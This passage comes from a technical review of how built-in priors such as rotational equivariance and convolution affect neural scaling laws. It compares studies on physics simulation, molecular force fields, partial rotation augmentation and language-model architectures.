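The equivariant network had about half the loss of the standard one at every budget. The standard network would need about 13 times the compute to match it (2^(1/0.268)). The 95% confidence intervals for the two compute exponents overlap, at 0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267, so the results are consistent with a constant ratio between the losses. By the central estimates, the standard network's loss falls from 2.3 to 1.8 times the equivariant network's over the tested range, and the two would be equal at about 10²⁷ operations. That extrapolation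 covers eight orders of magnitude and depends on a difference in exponents that may be noise.

The practical saving may be much smaller than 13-fold. Brehmer and colleagues counted operations, assuming that the hardware ran both networks equally efficiently, but training times differed by up to a factor of ten between runs with the same count. The equivariant network used the GPUs inefficiently because it consists of many small operations.

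In a second experiment, they fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training tokens from 2 million to 200 billion. The equivariant network's lead grew as data became scarcer. Randomly rotating, shifting and reflecting the scenes on each pass removed this increase in the lead, and after thousands of passes the standard network was as data-efficient as the equivariant one. When each scene appeared only once, this augmentation made no difference and the standard network stayed behind. Augmentation made up for the shortage of data but not for the extra compute needed without the prior, as Steiner and colleagues had found with ViTs.

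The two networks also differed in how extra compute was best divided between parameters and data. For the standard network, the optimal parameter count grew as C^0.29 and the optimal amount of data as C^0.71, close to the exponents of 0.35 and 0.65 that Bachmann and colleagues found for plain MLPs. For the equivariant network, the exponents were 0.68 and 0.32. This fits Bachmann and colleagues' suggestion that more of the compute should go to data when a network has weaker priors.

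### Different exponents for molecular force fields

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) found that a prior's advantage can grow with scale. A force field predicts a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms, which would otherwise require a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. Rotating the molecule leaves the energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it.

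They trained four kinds of message-passing network on up to 34 million molecules. In these networks, each atom repeatedly updates its features with information from other atoms. The unconstrained network uses raw relative positions and has no built-in rotational symmetry. EGNN carries vectors that rotate with the molecule. GemNet-OC uses distances and angles, which don't change when the molecule rotates, and considers up to four atoms at a time. eSEN carries higher-order tensors, which can describe an atom's surroundings in finer directional detail than a single vector can.

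| Network | Exponent for data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for compute | Extra compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 | 130 times |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 | 6 times |

In these results, better architectures make the curve steeper, contrary to the common view that they only lower it. The compute exponents of the unconstrained network and eSEN differ by 0.26, so the ratio of their losses grows about 1.8-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. The exponents rose in broadly the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in GPU-hours, so the result also holds when slow implementations are taken into account.

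The differences are also too large to be explained by the theory that ties the exponent to the data's intrinsic dimension d. The molecules have about 27 atoms on average, or 81 coordinates, and ignoring orientation removes only three of them. If the exponent for parameters were 4/d, reducing d from 81 to 78 would raise it by 4%, but the measured exponent nearly tripled.

Some of the benefit comes from how richly a network can describe geometry, not from rotational symmetry alone. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect that symmetry but have very different exponents, and raising the highest order of eSEN's tensors from 2 to 4 made its curve steeper, although both versions are equivariant. The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline, and a better unconstrained design might have a steeper curve. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not train ordinary Transformers stably on this task, and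 their unconstrained message-passing network got worse when they added layers.

Augmentation did not change the exponent. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network on 1% of the data for 100 epochs, it eventually overfitted and stopped following its power law. With random rotations, it followed the law again with the same exponent of about 0.14, as if it were seeing new molecules, while eSEN's lead kept growing. They also added a loss term that penalized errors on five random rotations of each molecule. This left the compute exponent unchanged but made training take six times as much compute.

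The two studies also differ on how parameters affect the loss. Brehmer and colleagues measured a higher parameter exponent for the network without built-in symmetry, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured a lower one. In the force-field study, the best split between parameters and data was roughly equal for all four architectures. The lack of a prior did not shift the balance towards data, as was also the case with the Transformers trained to predict pixels.

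### Training on only some of the rotations

Augmentation can replace a prior only if it includes the right transformations. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) tested whether scale could compensate when augmentation includes only some of them. Wang trained MLPs to predict the next state of a synthetic system. In two dimensions, the training data covered half of all rotations. In three dimensions, it covered rotations of up to 90° about any axis, about 18% of the total.

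Wang trained MLPs of width 64, 256 and 1,024 on 256, 1,024 and 4,096 scenes, keeping the number of training steps fixed and repeating each combination with five random seeds. The score was the error on rotations outside the covered range divided by the error inside it. An equivariant network has a ratio of exactly 1 if the task has the same symmetry, because rotation preserves lengths:

‖f(Rx) − Ry‖ = ‖R(f(x) − y)‖ = ‖f(x) − y‖

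The equivariant network, with about 3,500 parameters, did have a ratio of 1. Wang points out that this mainly confirms that the code is correct and doesn't mean that the error is low.

None of the MLPs came close. In two dimensions, the ratio rose from 29.8 for the smallest network and dataset to 48.9 for the largest. It rose because more data reduced the error faster inside the covered range than outside it, not because predictions for the missing rotations got worse. In three dimensions, larger networks helped but more data did not, and the ratio stayed between 41 and 106.

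When the training data covered every rotation, the ratio fell to 1.06 in two dimensions and 1.46 in three. In a further experiment with full coverage, more data eventually brought the MLP's average error across rotations below the equivariant network's, although the MLP's predictions still didn't rotate exactly with the input. The missing rotations had been the main obstacle to accuracy, and neither more parameters nor more examples from the covered range could make up for their absence.

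The experiment ran on a laptop, and its largest MLP had about a million parameters. The synthetic rules used the same kinds of equivariant operation as the equivariant network, which gave that network an advantage. The range of rotations also stayed fixed as the dataset grew, whereas a larger collection of photographs usually covers more viewpoints.

### Priors in language models

Language has no known symmetry as exact as rotation in physics, so the choice of prior is less obvious. An early study, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), compared ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, all trained for the same number of steps on English web text. For three of them, the table gives the loss (the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) and the slope of a straight line fitted to performance against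 compute.

| Size | Transformer | Lightweight convolution | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.50 | – |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.95 | 1.90 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| Fitted slope | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The convolutional model nearly matched the Transformer at the smallest size but trailed by 0.26 at the largest. Many researchers expected this pattern in vision, with a prior helping small networks and holding large ones back. Locality may suit text less well than photographs, because a word can depend on another many sentences earlier.

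The Mixer slope is less convincing. Mixer's loss was 0.12 to 0.15 above the Transformer's at every size in the table, so the gap barely changed. The Transformer's steeper slope may come partly from its tiny version, which has no Mixer counterpart in the main results. Both slopes also come from fits without an irreducible-error term, so they aren't comparable with the exponents for force fields.

Tay and colleagues found that the best architecture changed with scale. Performer, which uses an approximation of attention that takes less compute, scaled poorly, with a slope of 0.25. They concluded that large changes to attention were risky for expensive training runs. They trained all the models for equally long, so the study shows the effect of model size, not of more data.

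Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a much smaller change in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*. They kept the Transformer but learned its nonlinear functions from a source dataset, one for the MLP layers and one for the attention layers. Each function was a series of straight segments defined by 64 numbers. They then trained new models from scratch, carrying over only these 128 numbers and keeping them frozen.

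Teney and colleagues trained more than 6,000 models on seven datasets of natural language, code and school mathematics. For all seven, functions learned on a dataset improved new models trained on it. Functions learned on natural language usually also helped with code, while those learned on mathematics made models worse at both. Functions learned from scrambled text, which has the same words without their structure, worked very poorly, so the useful prior reflected more than word frequencies.

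The gains were modest in fully trained models. On a set of mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.0% with 4 layers and from 88.4% to 89.7% with 12, so the extra depth did not remove the benefit. But the models had only 40 to 120 million parameters, and Teney and colleagues describe the effect of further scaling as an open question. Learning the functions also took compute, so a gain at equal training length does not establish a gain at equal total compute.

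Sutton's objection mostly doesn't apply to this kind of prior, because an algorithm finds it instead of a researcher. Sutton recommends building in methods that can discover structure, and the learned functions are a small example. They also show that a prior can come from data and still improve later training.

### Why the answer depends on the field

These fields differ partly in whether the prior is exactly true. A molecule's energy is the same in every orientation, so building in that fact excludes no correct answer. The assumptions behind convolution are only approximately true of photographs. Shifting an object usually leaves its label unchanged, but a large shift can push it out of the frame, and distant parts of the picture can help identify the object.

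Wang made the symmetry inexact by adding an effect tied to one fixed direction in space, which the equivariant network cannot represent. With 512 training examples, the network's average error across all rotations rose from 0.44 to 0.84. An MLP trained on the same limited range of orientations was more accurate within that range but slightly worse across all rotations, at 0.94. An approximate prior can therefore raise the lowest achievable error and still help with unfamiliar inputs.

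Data is also harder to get in some fields than in vision, where captioned photographs are available by the billion. A force field is trained on quantum-mechanical calculations, and each new example takes more computing. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, argue that built-in symmetry can be decisive when data is this hard to produce. But scarcity can't fully explain the benefit of symmetry, since the equivariant network of Brehmer and colleagues kept its advantage when simulated data was practically unlimited.

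Tasks also differ in the precision they need. A simulation feeds each prediction into the next, so small violations of a symmetry can accumulate. In one of Wang's tests, an MLP's departure from exact rotational symmetry grew from 2% of the size of its output after one step to 37% after sixteen. Lippmann and Hamprecht also emphasize that consistent predictions help keep long simulations stable. An image classifier makes one prediction and only has to score the correct class highest, so a small violation often has no effect.

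A low error floor also makes a constant advantage easier to see. Both physics studies fitted their curves with a floor of about zero, so a network with twice the reducible loss also has about twice the total loss. On ImageNet, irreducible error and faulty labels could hide much of an equally large advantage.

Augmentation can replace some priors better than others. It works well for a physical symmetry because researchers know every valid transformation and can compute exactly how each one changes the answer. In images, training on shifted copies can similarly replace much of weight sharing. Augmentation is a poor substitute for locality, which limits the pixels a unit can combine. No particular change to the image corresponds to that limit, so augmentation can encourage locality only indirectly.

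A built-in prior may not be worthwhile even when the physical symmetry is exact. Brehmer and colleagues note that AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, uses a non-equivariant design with data augmentation. A simpler architecture can be easier to run efficiently, and a large system's accuracy depends on many things besides symmetry.

The force-field results make it unsafe to assume that plain MLPs and convolutional networks have the same scaling exponent on images, but they don't imply that the convolutional exponent must be higher. In the matched tests on captioned photographs, pure convolutional networks trailed Transformers by less as data grew, but both designs share weights across the image. The unconstrained networks in the two physics studies also share weights, across triangles or atoms. Even the comparison with the largest difference in exponents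 therefore doesn't test weight sharing, the prior that a plain MLP most conspicuously lacks.
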